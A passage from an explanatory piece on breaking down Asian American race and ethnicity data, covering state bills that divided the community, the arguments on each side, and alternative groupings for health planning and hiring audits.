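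The EEOC argues that the burden of the existing form already outweighs its benefits. *Participatory Approaches to Addressing Missing COVID-19 Race and Ethnicity Data* warns that a very long list of ethnicities could be too burdensome for disease surveillance and would produce samples too small for many analyses. It suggests separating only the largest local groups, as Hawaii did with its Covid-19 figures. Similarly, an employer in St. Paul could count Hmong applicants separately, and one in Houston could count Vietnamese applicants.

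State bills to collect more detailed data on ethnicity have divided Asian Americans. In California, Southeast Asian organizations supported a 2016 bill, while many Chinese American activists protested against it. A similar bill in Massachusetts drew protests soon afterward.

Opponents asked why the bills singled out Asians when White and Black Americans also have varied origins. Many suspected that universities would use the data to limit the number of Chinese students, and some compared the proposals to the registration of Chinese immigrants during the exclusion era. Others thought that subdividing the community would weaken it politically, which was a serious concern because the category began as a political alliance.

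Supporters replied that the pooled average was already hurting Hmong and Cambodian students, because colleges assumed these students needed no help. California's legislators removed public colleges from the bill and kept its requirements for health data, and the governor signed it. The compromise addressed the fear about admissions but left out the education data that many supporters had wanted most. The 2024 federal standard better addresses the complaint about singling out Asians, because its detailed categories cover every racial group.

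Some researchers would divide the category by something other than ethnicity. Dong, Shaff and colleagues (2025), in *Toward better data disaggregation*, used a statistical method called latent class analysis to look for subgroups with similar social and economic circumstances, starting with a survey of 1,026 Asian American and Pacific Islander people. *Disparity in Obesity and Hypertension Risks* suggests that refugee status is sometimes more useful than ethnicity.

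Groupings like these may work well for planning health services but are less suitable for a hiring audit. An employer or language model that reads a surname is more likely to infer nationality than refugee history, and Title VII protects national origin but not refugee status.
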